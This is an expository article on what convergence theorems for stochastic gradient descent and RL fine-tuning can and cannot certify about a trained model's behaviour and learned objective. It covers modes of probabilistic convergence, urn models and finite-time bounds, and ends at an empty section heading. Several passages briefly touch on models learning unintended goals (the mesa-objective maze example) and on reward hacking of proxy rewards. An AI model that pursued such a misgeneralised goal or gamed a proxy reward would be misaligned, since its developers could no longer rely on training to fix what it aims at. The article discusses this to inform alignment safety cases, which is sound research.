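# What convergence theorems for stochastic training can certify about a model's final behaviour

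## What a convergence theorem says and what people want it to show

Convergence theorems for stochastic training describe what happens to a machine learning model when a partly random procedure adjusts it repeatedly. A typical theorem states that some quantity settles down. For example, the model's average error approaches a limit, or its internal numbers stop moving. These results go back to work by Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro in the early 1950s on solving an equation from noisy measurements. They now cover the methods that train neural networks, under assumptions that vary widely between theorems.

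Some arguments for the safety of AI systems need a premise that training has converged. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case whose opening claim is such a premise, and *Learning Theory*, a list of research problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, states that guarantees of this type hold only if training converges sufficiently. But people want to conclude something about how the finished model will act, or what it aims at, and it takes several further steps to get there from a limit for the average error.

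### Training as a random process

A model is a function f_θ that takes an input x, such as a photograph or the beginning of a sentence, and returns an output f_θ(x), such as a label or a list of probabilities for the next word. The parameters θ are the numbers inside the model that training changes. A large language model has billions of them. The model's behaviour is the map from inputs to outputs that the parameters define.

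The loss L(θ) used in training is the average error over examples, as a function of the parameters θ. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, distinguishes two such averages. The expected risk averages over the training distribution, the probability distribution from which examples come. The empirical risk averages over the finite set of examples collected. Only the empirical risk can be computed in practice, and a low empirical risk does not by itself imply a low expected risk.

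The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. An exact gradient requires a pass through every example. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes do with an estimate from one example or a small batch, and moves the parameters a short way against it:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η_t g_t

Here θ_t is the iterate, meaning the parameters after t updates; g_t is the estimated gradient; and η_t is the step size, also called the learning rate. The estimate is noisy but unbiased: its average over the random choice of example equals the true gradient at θ_t. For Weissmann this is the key property, because it lets one treat SGD as ordinary gradient descent plus noise with mean zero. (Much practical training shuffles the data and runs through it in order, so successive examples are not independent and the property holds only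 roughly.)

Randomness enters through the starting parameters, through the order or sampling of the examples, and in some methods through extra noise during training, so two runs with the same code and data end with different parameters. For language models with 300 million parameters, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in final loss of about 0.008 when both the initial parameters and the data order changed from run to run, and nearly as much when only one of them changed. Five runs per condition were too few to show which source matters more. For image generators, *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports that the spread between runs in a standard quality score stayed at one or two per cent of the score's mean and did not shrink as training converged. A control with 24 repeat runs fixed all the intended random draws and left only rounding differences from parallel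 hardware, which did not account for the spread.

Language models usually go through a further stage, reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, in which nobody has to supply the right output. The model now counts as a policy π_θ: given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π_θ(y | x) to each response y. It generates responses, a reward function r scores them, and the updates make high-scoring responses more probable. In the usual form, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out, the aim is to maximise

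J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where the average E runs over prompts and over responses that the model itself samples. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, and β sets the price of moving. Some recent systems leave this penalty out, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

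A simple update rule for this stage, REINFORCE, estimates the gradient of the expected reward by (r − b) ∇ log π_θ(y | x), where b can be the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. The update then makes above-average responses more likely and below-average responses less likely. This differs from ordinary SGD in two ways. Each update changes the policy and therefore the data for the next update. The reward in the formula is also a proxy for a true reward that the developers have in mind but cannot compute, so any proof that expected reward converges applies only to the proxy.

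### The five parts of a theorem

Every convergence theorem has five parts: an algorithm, a set of assumptions, the quantity that converges, the sense in which it converges, and the set of values it converges to. Two theorems about "the convergence of SGD" can differ in everything but the algorithm.

The smallest useful example has one parameter. Suppose the data are numbers z, drawn independently from a distribution with mean m and variance σ², and the model ignores its input and always outputs θ. With an error of ½(θ − z)² on each example, the expected loss is

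L(θ) = ½(θ − m)² + ½σ²

which is a parabola with its lowest point at θ = m. A single draw z_t gives the gradient estimate g_t = θ_t − z_t, so the SGD update becomes θ_{t+1} = (1 − η_t)θ_t + η_t z_t. The new parameter is a weighted average of the old one and the latest data point. Now subtract m from both sides, square, and take the expectation. The cross term vanishes, because z_t has mean m and is independent of θ_t, and what remains is

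E[(θ_{t+1} − m)²] = (1 − η_t)² E[(θ_t − m)²] + η_t² σ²

Each update shrinks the old error and adds new noise. Weissmann proves an inequality with the same two terms for all smooth, strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere at least as much as some fixed parabola.

Whether θ_t converges to m depends on the step sizes. If η_t = 1/(t+1), then θ_t is the average of the first t data points. Its expected squared distance from m is σ²/t, and by the strong law of large numbers it converges to m with probability 1. If the step size is a constant η, the expected squared distance levels off at ησ²/(2 − η), which for η = 0.1 is about 5% of the variance of the data. The parameter then keeps fluctuating around m however long training lasts.

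| Part | Decreasing steps | Constant steps |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | SGD with η_t = 1/(t+1) | SGD with η_t = η |
| Assumptions | quadratic loss; independent draws with finite variance | the same, and 0 < η < 2 |
| Quantity | the parameter θ_t | the expected squared distance of θ_t from m |
| Sense | almost surely, and also in expected squared distance | as an ordinary sequence of numbers |
| Set | the single point m, the global minimiser | the single number ησ²/(2 − η) |

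Both columns are correct convergence theorems for SGD on the same loss. In the right-hand one the parameter itself never converges.

A theorem certifies a claim about a trained model if the claim follows by proof from assumptions that someone can check for that training run. A theorem can do this for the parabola, because the loss is quadratic by construction and one can arrange for independent draws. With a bound on σ², the formula σ²/t also gives an error figure for a run that stops. After 10,000 examples, the root-mean-square error is a hundredth of σ. The almost sure statement alone gives no figure for any particular stopping time. Weissmann, like most work on the theory, doesn't address stopping rules and studies the limit as the number of updates tends to infinity.

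More often, the assumptions don't match. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook (Bista, 2026), lists assuming that tabular convergence transfers to neural networks as one of the field's pitfalls. Tabular theorems assume that the algorithm stores a separate value for each situation. A neural network shares its parameters across situations, so an update for one situation changes the output for others, and the theorem, though true, certifies nothing about the network.

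### Four links from loss to objective

In the one-parameter example, a limit for θ settles everything there is to know about the model. It gives the same output on every input, so its behaviour in training is its behaviour anywhere. In a neural network these things come apart, and an inference from convergence to the character of the trained model runs through four links:

1. **Loss or parameters.** The training score, or the numbers inside the model, settle down.
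2. **Behaviour on the training distribution.** The model responds in a particular way to inputs of the kind on which it trained.
3. **Behaviour elsewhere.** The model responds in a particular way to inputs of other kinds.
4. **Learned objective.** The model has a particular goal.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the toy example of an agent that trains on mazes and receives a reward of 1 if it reaches a door. All the doors in training are red. If the average reward converges to its maximum, the agent reliably reaches red doors in mazes like the training ones. But if a maze contained a blue door and a red object that is not a door, the agent could head for either. Convergence also doesn't establish the agent's objective, because "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards throughout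 training.

Most of the mathematics of SGD is openly limited to training. Weissmann divides the theory of learning into approximation (whether the class of models contains a good one), training (finding it) and generalisation (how it does on unseen data), and treats only training. Experiments suggest that conclusions about a model's behaviour do not follow automatically from convergence. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier could still distinguish the outputs of language models that had the same data and objective and differed only in initial weights or data order. The trace of the initial weights did fade as training went on. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), changing the initial weights and data order did not affect accuracy on familiar inputs but clearly affected it on unfamiliar ones. The general reason, according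 to UK AISI, is that infinitely many functions match the training data and differ elsewhere.

### Two readings of "learned objective"

The learned objective is the hardest of the four to state, because the phrase has two meanings. One is the goal that best explains what the trained model does across situations, which Hubinger and colleagues call the behavioural objective. MacDermott and colleagues formalise this meaning in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They treat a system as directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its actions by assuming it is optimising for that goal. They compare its actions with those of a family of hypothetical agents, one for each attainable level of success, each acting as randomly as that level allows, so that a clumsy agent can still count as having a goal.

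The phrase can also mean a goal represented inside the model, which the model uses to select among possible outputs. Hubinger and colleagues call this the mesa-objective. On their account, whether a system has one depends on its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. A bottle cap can be described as optimising for keeping water in a bottle, but it does not search through options. So even a complete proof about behaviour on every possible input would not determine the represented goal.

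Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either reading picks out anything objective. A mouse that runs through a maze towards cheese may have the goal of eating that piece, eating any piece, or staving off hunger, and its path does not show which. They argue that looking inside the mouse does not help much, since somebody must first decide how finely to distinguish goals. If they are right, there would be no defined quantity here for a convergence theorem to be about. MacDermott and colleagues do define one, but it is relative to a goal, or a list of candidate goals, that a person has to write down, so a proof about it would not cover goals that nobody thought to list.

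Measurement on real models is at an early stage. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grid mazes to a goal square. One version of the maze contained a key that opened nothing. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. The key could be a weak second goal or just a distraction, and we can't tell which from the success rate. The team also decoded a coarse map of the maze, including the goal's position, from the model's internal activations. This is evidence that the model represents where the goal square is, but not enough to show that it represents reaching the square as a goal. The team argues that behavioural tests need to be supplemented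 with this kind of inspection.

"Values" is a more demanding word. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz writes in *Understanding values* (2022) that one defining feature of human values is that they "transcend specific actions and situations". Applied to a model, the word means objectives that hold across situations, and whether a given model has any is a further empirical question. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared nine language models on eleven traits, including anger and fear, in five deployment contexts. The models' rankings varied by context, with agreement averaging 0.66 on a scale where 1 means the same order in every context, and every model changed rank on at least one trait. Traits like these are not objectives, so the result does not show that models lack values. It does count against inferring a model's values from its behaviour in a single setting, such as training.

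## Convergence in expectation, in probability and almost surely

Two runs of the same training code can produce different models, so a theorem about training has to specify what it means for a random quantity to converge. Probability theory has several definitions, and a procedure can converge under one but not another. The definition a theorem uses determines what a developer can conclude about the single run that produced a given model.

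### The definitions

Let ω be all the random choices in one training run, and let X_n(ω) ≥ 0 measure the error at checkpoint n, the nth copy of the model saved during training. This error could be the gap between the loss at that checkpoint and the value the loss should approach. Because ω is random, X_n is a random variable, and "X_n tends to zero" can mean three different things.

| Mode | Formula | Plain reading |
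|---|---|---|
| In expectation | E[X_n] → 0 | The average error over all possible runs tends to zero |
| In probability | P(X_n > ε) → 0 for every ε > 0 | At a late enough checkpoint, the share of runs with error above ε is as small as one likes |
| Almost surely | P(X_n → 0) = 1 | With probability 1, the individual run's error tends to zero |

Almost sure convergence is equivalent to the condition that, for every ε > 0, P(X_k > ε for some k ≥ n) → 0 as n → ∞. It therefore concerns all the later checkpoints of one run together, whereas convergence in probability concerns one checkpoint at a time, across many runs.

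The condition X_n ≥ 0 matters for convergence in expectation because, without it, positive and negative errors can cancel. If a parameter is equally likely to be 1 above or 1 below its target at every checkpoint, its expected value equals the target even though every run stays 1 away from it. Convergence theorems therefore use a nonnegative quantity, such as a squared distance or the squared length of the gradient.

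A weaker mode, convergence in distribution, requires only that the distribution of outcomes over runs approach a fixed limit. Formally, P(θ_n ≤ a) → P(θ ≤ a) at every a where the right-hand side is continuous. The constant-step example on the parabola converges in this sense because a histogram of θ_n over many runs stops changing, even though no single run comes to rest.

Almost sure convergence implies convergence in probability, because the share of runs with a large error at checkpoint n is at most the share with a large error at n or any later checkpoint, and that share tends to zero. Convergence in expectation also implies convergence in probability, because the average of non-negative errors cannot tend to zero while a fixed share of runs have large errors. Convergence in probability implies convergence in distribution, and the reverse holds if the limit is a constant. Without further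 conditions, neither convergence in expectation nor almost sure convergence implies the other.

### Frequent small defects and rare large ones

Suppose the defect X_n at checkpoint n is 1 with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise, independently of all other checkpoints. Its expectation and the probability that it differs from zero are both 1/n, so X_n converges to zero in expectation and in probability.

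It does not converge almost surely. The chance that a run gets from checkpoint 1,000 to checkpoint 1,000,000 without a defect is

(1000/1001) × (1001/1002) × … × (999,999/1,000,000) = 1000/1,000,000

or 0.1%. The same cancellation works from any starting point, and the product goes to zero as the end point recedes. With probability 1, then, the defect returns infinitely often. A developer who ships checkpoint 1,000,000, having chosen it in advance, faces a risk of one in a million. One who keeps training and always serves the latest checkpoint will meet the defect again and again, at longer and longer intervals.

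Now suppose the defect is rarer and more serious, with size n² and probability 1/n² at checkpoint n, again independently. The chance of any defect after checkpoint n is 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero. So with probability 1 each run has a last defect and is clean from then on, which is almost sure convergence. But the expectation is n² × 1/n² = 1 at every checkpoint. After checkpoint 1,000, only about one run in a thousand will show the defect again, but its size will then be over a million, which keeps the expectation at 1.

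Such a split can occur in SGD itself. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one parameter θ, a step size of 1 and two training examples, whose losses are ½θ² and (3/2)θ². Each update uses one of the two examples, chosen with equal probability. The first example multiplies θ by 0, and the second multiplies it by −2. After t updates, θ is zero unless every draw was the second example, which has probability 2^(−t), and θ is then (−2)^t times its starting value. So θ converges to zero almost surely, but if it starts at 1, its expected square is 4^t × 2^(−t) = 2^t, which grows without limit.

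An experiment would probably give the wrong value for that expectation. After 20 updates, the true average of θ² is about a million, but there is a 99.9% chance that all 1,000 runs in a batch have reached zero, in which case the measured average would be exactly zero.

*Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the general condition for processes of this type, in which each update multiplies the distance from a point by a random factor 1 − ηh. The distance converges to zero in probability if and only if the average of log|1 − ηh| is negative. The average of (1 − ηh)² must be below 1 for the expected squared distance to converge to zero, which is a stricter condition because squaring gives rare large factors much more weight. If the factor is 0.1 or −2 with equal probability, the average logarithm is about −0.8 and the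 average square is about 2, so the distance converges to zero in probability but its expected square does not.

There is some evidence that this matters for language models. Meterez and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model, replaced its loss near saved checkpoints with a quadratic approximation, and ran SGD on the approximation with different step sizes and batch sizes. If stability depended on the expected square, halving the step size and the batch size together could never make a stable setting unstable. They found settings where it did, and infer that in some phases of training the typical run is stable although the expected square is not. The evidence is indirect, and it comes from ten random seeds per setting on an approximate loss. The team also had to remove the most extreme 1% of training sequences, because nearly every setting diverged when they were included.

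Under extra conditions, one mode of convergence can imply another. If X_n never exceeds some constant C, then E[X_n] ≤ ε + C · P(X_n > ε), so convergence in probability implies convergence in expectation, and therefore almost sure convergence does too. An error rate meets this condition because it lies between 0 and 1. The usual loss for language models does not, because it is the negative logarithm of a probability and has no upper limit. Conversely, convergence in expectation implies almost sure convergence if the expectations shrink fast enough for E[X_1] + E[X_2] + … to be finite. The total error over the whole run then has a finite expectation, so it is finite with probability 1, and its non-negative terms must tend to zero. The expectations 1/n in the first example narrowly miss this condition. Keeping only checkpoints 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would give defect probabilities of 1, 1/4,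 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which have a finite sum, so this subsequence would converge almost surely.

### A limit that differs from run to run

So far the limit has been a known number, but under almost sure convergence the limit can also be random. Every run then settles, though different runs may settle in different places.

The standard example is Pólya's urn. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) traces it to work that George Pólya published from 1923 on, partly to model the spread of disease. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. At each step someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another ball of the same colour. The fraction of red balls converges almost surely, and its limit is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so a limit between 0.1 and 0.2 is as likely as one between 0.8 and 0.9. Pemantle says people outside probability theory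 often need a lengthy explanation of this.

The reason is that the urn has no preferred direction. If a fraction x of N balls is red, the expected fraction after the next draw is

(xN + x)/(N + 1) = x

so the fraction is as likely to drift up as down, in the sense that its expected change is zero. Meanwhile each new ball counts for less, because the urn is fuller. The fraction comes to rest since its moves get smaller, and not because anything pulls it to a particular value. Early draws therefore have a lasting effect. If the first ball drawn is red, the expected limit rises from 1/2 to 2/3. By the time the urn holds 60 red and 40 black balls, the limit has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.05. The course of the run gradually reveals where it is going, but nothing in the rules reveals it beforehand.

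A small change to the rules removes the randomness from the limit. In Friedman's urn, each draw adds some balls of the colour drawn and a smaller positive number of the other colour. The red fraction converges to 1/2 in almost every run, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other. In a third version, the new ball takes the majority colour among three draws, and the urn becomes all red or all black in the limit.

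Pemantle treats all of these urns as instances of one scheme, in which step n moves the state by about 1/n times the sum of an average drift and noise. SGD with decreasing step sizes has the same form, with the downhill direction of the loss as the drift. The drift can fix the limit in advance if the loss has a single lowest point, as in Friedman's urn, but the limit can depend on the run if the loss is flat in some directions or has several low regions. Theorems on SGD allow for this. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues, 2020) proves that the iterates converge almost surely to a "possibly random" connected set of stationary points. In a similar theorem of Weissmann's, the loss converges to a random variable instead of a fixed number.

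### Bounds for a run that stops

All the statements above are limits, and a limit by itself doesn't constrain any finite checkpoint, because changing the first trillion values of X_n would leave the limit the same. Even if every run eventually stops having defects, the wait can be very long. In the example with defects of size n², almost every run has a last defect at some finite checkpoint, but the average number of that checkpoint across runs is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. A long stretch without defects also doesn't prove that the last one has passed.

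A guarantee for a run that actually stops has to name the checkpoint. A finite-time high-probability bound has the form

P(X_n ≤ B(n, δ)) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the share of runs allowed to fail and B is an explicit function of n and δ. With δ = 0.01, for example, at least 99% of runs have an error of at most B(n, 0.01) at checkpoint n.

The simplest way to get such a bound is from an expected error, by Markov's inequality: for a non-negative X and any a > 0,

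P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X]/a

Runs with an error of at least a contribute at least a times their share of all runs to the average error E[X], so their share cannot exceed E[X]/a. If the expected excess loss at the final checkpoint is 0.01, at most 10% of runs have an excess loss of 0.1 or more, and at most 1% have an excess loss of 1 or more.

The inequality uses only the sign and mean of X, so it is often very loose. In the parabola example with decreasing steps, where the root-mean-square error after 10,000 examples is σ/100, it shows only that at most 4% of runs end more than 0.05σ away from m. If the data follow a normal distribution, the true share is about one in 1.7 million, because 0.05σ is five standard deviations of the error. The expected error alone does not distinguish these two cases. *From Imperfect Information to Controlled Steps* (2026) notes more generally that bounds in expectation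 can be "blind" to whether the noise has light or heavy tails, meaning whether extreme gradient estimates are vanishingly rare or merely uncommon.

Because Markov's inequality is loose, relying on it increases computing time. Suppose a developer wants an excess loss below 0.1 in all but one run in 1,000. Markov's inequality guarantees this only if the expected excess loss is at most 0.0001. Reaching that level takes 1,000 times as many updates as reaching 0.1 if the expected excess loss falls in proportion to 1/t, and a million times as many if it falls in proportion to 1/√t.

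Repeating the training run takes less computation. A developer who trains until the expected excess is a third of the target has at most a 1/3 chance of missing the target in any one run, and the chance that seven independent runs all miss it is at most 1/2187. The number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. The developer must also identify which run succeeded, for instance by measuring the loss on fresh examples. *From low probability to high confidence in stochastic convex optimization* (2019) develops general procedures whose overhead is also logarithmic in 1/δ, without restrictive assumptions about the noise, for a class of convex (bowl-shaped) losses.

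For a single run of ordinary SGD, a bound that grows only logarithmically in 1/δ usually requires stronger assumptions. Many proofs assume light-tailed noise, as *High-Probability Convergence of SGD via Batched Updates* (2026) notes. *Taming the Tails of Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Interpolation Regime* (2026) proves a bound for smooth convex losses that matches the rate in expectation up to a factor of log(1/δ), but only where the model can fit all its training data perfectly. With heavy-tailed noise, Markov's inequality introduces a factor of 1/δ, and *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (2025) gives a lower bound with a similar dependence on δ for SGD whose step sizes are set in advance. At δ = 0.001, 1/δ is 1,000, while log(1/δ) is about 7.

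These bounds also apply only to a checkpoint chosen in advance. If each of 1,000 checkpoints has a failure probability of up to 0.1%, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 100%. A guarantee for a whole stretch of training requires a separate proof or a smaller δ at each checkpoint.

### Over runs and over inputs

In all these statements, the probability is over ω, the randomness of training. Mertikopoulos and colleagues make this explicit in their set-up, where chance enters through the random seeds behind the gradient estimates. The inputs that a trained model later receives have their own probability distribution, which a theorem about ω does not cover, so "with probability 1" means "in almost every run", not "on every input".

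Suppose a classifier faces 100 equally likely inputs and its error rate converges to 1% with probability 1. Every run may fail on the same input, or the failing input may vary from run to run. The convergence guarantee is the same in both cases. In the first case, a user with that input will get a wrong answer however many times the model is retrained with a new seed. In the second, another run would probably fix this user's problem and create one for somebody else.

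An expected error rate mixes the two kinds of probability, because it is an average over inputs and then over runs. A value of 0.1% could mean that every run fails on one input in a thousand, or that one run in a thousand fails on every input and the rest are perfect. Markov's inequality implies that, at this value, at most 10% of runs can have an error rate of 1% or more. Even for a run with a low error rate, estimating how many failures to expect among millions of deployed outputs requires assumptions about where the inputs come from.

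A real run also gets its random numbers from a deterministic generator, so a given seed always produces the same sequence. Applying a statement about ω to such a run requires assuming that the generator's output behaves like true randomness in the ways the proof uses.

### One model, trained once

*High-Probability Convergence Guarantees of Decentralized SGD* (2025) points out that developers of large language models often cannot afford more than one training run. A developer who can afford only one cannot use the seven-run remedy, and an average over runs mostly describes models that the developer will never train. Suppose such a developer stops at checkpoint n.

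Without a rate, a limit in expectation or in probability gives the developer no numerical guarantee after n updates, because n might be too small. If the theorem gives a rate with known constants, Markov's inequality converts the expected error at that point into a bound on the probability of a large error, though that bound may be weak. A high-probability bound limits this probability directly, and usually more tightly. The 2025 paper compares the two approaches for the chance that a run misses a fixed error target. The bound derived from mean-square error shrinks as a negative power of the number of updates, while the high-probability bound shrinks exponentially.

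Almost sure convergence applies to this particular run, which would converge with probability one if training continued forever. The developer still doesn't know how far the run was from its limit at checkpoint n or, if the limit is random as in Pólya's urn, which limit it was approaching. Convergence in distribution is the weakest mode, but it is still useful here. If n is large and the limiting distribution is known, that distribution describes the population of models from which this one was drawn, including how much they vary.

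The hardest assumption to check is often the one about the tails of the noise. Heavy-tailed noise is common in the training of neural networks, according to the same 2025 paper, and can make one run differ widely from the average. A single run contains few rare events, so it provides little evidence of how bad they could be. Whether the finished model has a low average error on the training distribution is a narrower question, and a test on several thousand fresh examples will usually be more informative about it than any of these theorems, because the test measures the model that the run actually produced.

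## What is proved about stochastic gradient descent

The loss surface of a neural network usually has many valleys, ridges and plateaus. For a loss like this, the basic theorem on SGD proves that the gradient becomes small on average over the run, so training spends most of its time where the loss is nearly flat. It does not prove that the loss itself becomes small. The proof is half a page long, and most stronger results start from the inequality it uses.

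### From one update to a million

The proof needs three assumptions. The loss never falls below some value L_inf. The gradient estimate g_t is unbiased with variance at most σ², so that E‖g_t − ∇L(θ_t)‖² ≤ σ². And the loss is smooth, which here means that its gradient changes at a limited rate:

‖∇L(a) − ∇L(b)‖ ≤ ℓ‖a − b‖

for any two settings a and b of the parameters. The constant ℓ limits how sharply the loss can curve. It follows that, seen from any point a, the loss lies below a parabola:

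L(b) ≤ L(a) + ∇L(a)·(b − a) + (ℓ/2)‖b − a‖²

Now let a be the current iterate θ_t and b the next one, θ_t − ηg_t:

L(θ_{t+1}) ≤ L(θ_t) − η ∇L(θ_t)·g_t + (ℓη²/2)‖g_t‖²

The next step is to average over the random choice of examples at this update. The estimate g_t averages to the true gradient, and ‖g_t‖² averages to at most ‖∇L(θ_t)‖² + σ². If η ≤ 1/ℓ, collecting terms gives

E[L(θ_{t+1}) | θ_t] ≤ L(θ_t) − (η/2)‖∇L(θ_t)‖² + ℓη²σ²/2

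The middle term is the decrease in loss from moving downhill, and the last is the increase that noise can cause. The expected loss falls where the squared gradient norm exceeds ηℓσ² and may rise elsewhere.

Finally, add up these inequalities for t = 0 to T − 1. The losses cancel in pairs, except for the first and the last, and the last is at least L_inf. With Δ = L(θ_0) − L_inf for the initial excess loss, dividing by ηT/2 gives

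(1/T) Σ E‖∇L(θ_t)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + ηℓσ²

Suppose Δ = ℓ = σ² = 1, the step size is a constant 0.01, and training lasts a million updates. The first term is then 0.0002 and the second is 0.01, so the average squared gradient is at most 0.0102. Training ten times as long lowers the bound only to 0.01002, and longer training can never bring it below 0.01, because the second term does not depend on T.

On the one-parameter parabola, the floor reflects how the algorithm actually behaves. The squared gradient is the squared distance from m, which levels off at about 0.005 on average for these numbers, half the value of the bound.

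A developer who knows T in advance can choose the step size that balances the two terms. For a million updates, that step size is about 0.0014, and the bound becomes 0.0028. In general, the balanced bound is 2√(2Δℓσ²/T), so making the typical gradient ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many updates.

### Step sizes that shrink

The floor disappears if the step size shrinks at a suitable speed. The classical requirements are the Robbins–Monro conditions:

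Σ η_t = ∞ and Σ η_t² < ∞

Step sizes proportional to 1/t^p have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares if p is above 1/2 and at most 1. According to Weissmann, Robbins and Monro proved that their procedure converges in mean square, and Blum proved in 1954 that it converges almost surely under these two conditions.

The first condition ensures that the steps are large enough in total for the parameter to reach the minimum. Suppose the gradients on the parabola have no noise and the step sizes are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which have a finite sum. Each update multiplies the distance from m by 1 − η_t, and the product 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … equals 1/2, so the parameter only approaches a point halfway between its start and the minimum. The second condition limits the noise. Each update adds variance of about η_t²σ², and the condition makes the sum of these terms finite, so the variance still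 to be added shrinks to zero.

The proof of almost sure convergence uses supermartingales. A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value, given the past, is never above its present value, like the fortune of a gambler who plays at unfavourable odds. Doob's convergence theorem implies that a supermartingale with a fixed lower bound converges with probability 1. To oscillate for ever, it would have to climb from some value a to a higher value b infinitely often. A gambler who joined the game at a and left at b each time would then make unlimited profits at unfavourable odds.

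The loss is not quite a supermartingale, because noise can raise its expected value. But one can add the cost of all the noise still to come:

S_t = L(θ_t) − L_inf + (ℓσ²/2)(η_t² + η_{t+1}² + …)

At each update, one noise term leaves the sum on the right and enters the expected loss, so the one-step inequality turns into

E[S_{t+1} | past] ≤ S_t − (η_t/2)‖∇L(θ_t)‖²

S_t is never negative, so it converges with probability 1. The sum on the right tends to zero, so the loss converges too, possibly to a different value in each run. The inequality also implies that Σ η_t‖∇L(θ_t)‖² is finite. Since the step sizes have an infinite sum, the gradient must come arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. A theorem of Robbins and Siegmund extends the argument to noise whose variance grows with the loss, and Weissmann uses this version.

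A gradient that keeps returning to zero could still grow again in between, so convergence to zero needs a separate proof. *Convergence Rate for the Last Iterate of Stochastic Gradient Descent Schemes* (2025) proves that the gradient tends to zero almost surely. If the loss on each example is also convex, the loss tends to its minimum.

### Where the parameters end up

Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove more about the parameters. They make five assumptions:

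- The loss is smooth, its slope never exceeds a constant G, and it has as many derivatives as the model has parameters.
- The parameters with a loss below any given level (short of the highest) form a bounded set, so the loss can't keep falling as the parameters run off to infinity.
- For some ε > 0, the parameters with a gradient smaller than ε also form a bounded set, which excludes plateaus at infinity.
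- The noise has mean zero and a finite qth moment, E‖noise‖^q ≤ σ^q, for some q ≥ 2.
- The step sizes are proportional to 1/n^p, with p above 2/(q + 2) and at most 1.

If only the variance of the noise is finite (q = 2), step sizes of the form 1/n^p need p > 1/2, as in the Robbins–Monro conditions. Lighter-tailed noise allows step sizes that shrink more slowly. If the noise is bounded, any p between 0 and 1 works, including p = 1/2, even though the squares of those step sizes have an infinite sum.

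Under these assumptions, the iterates stay bounded with probability 1 and converge to a connected set of stationary points on which the loss is constant. This set may contain more than one point. If it is a flat valley floor, for example, the theorem does not rule out the parameters drifting along it forever while the loss settles to a fixed value.

The proof compares SGD with gradient flow, the smooth path that a model would follow with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Each update counts as η_n units of time, where η_n is its step size. As the steps shrink, a fixed stretch of time contains more updates, their noise averages out, and the SGD path follows the flow more closely. The loss falls along the flow except at stationary points.

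Close tracking is not enough on its own. Mertikopoulos and colleagues give an example of a flow whose paths all approach height 0, and a curve that tracks the flow with vanishing error over any fixed length of time but stays at height 1 by escaping to infinity. Earlier proofs often assumed that the parameters stay bounded, and much of the work in this proof is showing that they do.

In their second theorem, Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that, from any starting point, SGD has probability 0 of converging to a strict saddle or to a smooth connected set of them (with some uniformity in the curvature). A strict saddle is a stationary point where the loss curves downwards in at least one direction, such as the origin for the loss ½(x² − y²). Exact gradient descent that starts with y = 0 keeps y = 0 and converges to this saddle. If noise moves y slightly off zero, each update multiplies y by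 1 + η, where η is the step size, and the run escapes.

This theorem also assumes that the noise never exceeds a fixed size and that it pushes in every direction. The second assumption means that, at every θ and for every direction u, the average of the positive part of noise·u exceeds some fixed c > 0. According to the paper, this holds for typical losses that average over at least as many examples as there are parameters. Without added noise, it fails for a model with more parameters than training examples, because the noise vectors span fewer dimensions than the parameter space and some directions get no noise. It also fails wherever a model fits every example perfectly, because the noise there is zero.

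Even when the theorem applies, it does not rule out convergence to a saddle without downward curvature or to a local minimum with a high loss, so it does not show that training reaches a global minimiser. A third theorem gives the rate of convergence near a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. A run that starts close enough to the minimum stays close with probability at least 1 − δ, and on runs that stay close, the expected squared distance from the minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/n^p.

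### Which checkpoint the bound describes

The almost sure results apply to the iterates themselves, but most give no convergence rate. The basic bound gives a rate for an average over T different models, not for the single model a developer releases.

The theorem applies exactly to a checkpoint drawn uniformly at random from the run, because the expected squared gradient at that checkpoint is the average in the theorem. The bound also holds for the checkpoint with the smallest gradient, but Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that finding it would require exact gradients throughout training.

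The argument gives a much weaker bound for the last iterate. With the numbers above, the summed inequality limits the expected excess loss after a million updates to 1 + 50 = 51. For a smooth loss, the squared gradient is at most 2ℓ times the excess loss, so its expectation is at most 102, which is 10,000 times the bound on the average. The standard proof therefore hardly constrains the last model, though this doesn't show that the model is bad.

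Another option is to average the parameters over the run. This is the classical choice for convex losses, where the loss at an average of several points is at most the average of their losses. Without convexity, this bound can fail badly. The smallest two-layer network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. If the correct output equals the input, the loss is proportional to (1 − ab)². The settings a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 both have zero loss, but their average is a = b = 0, where (1 − ab)² is 1.

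### The last iterate of a convex loss

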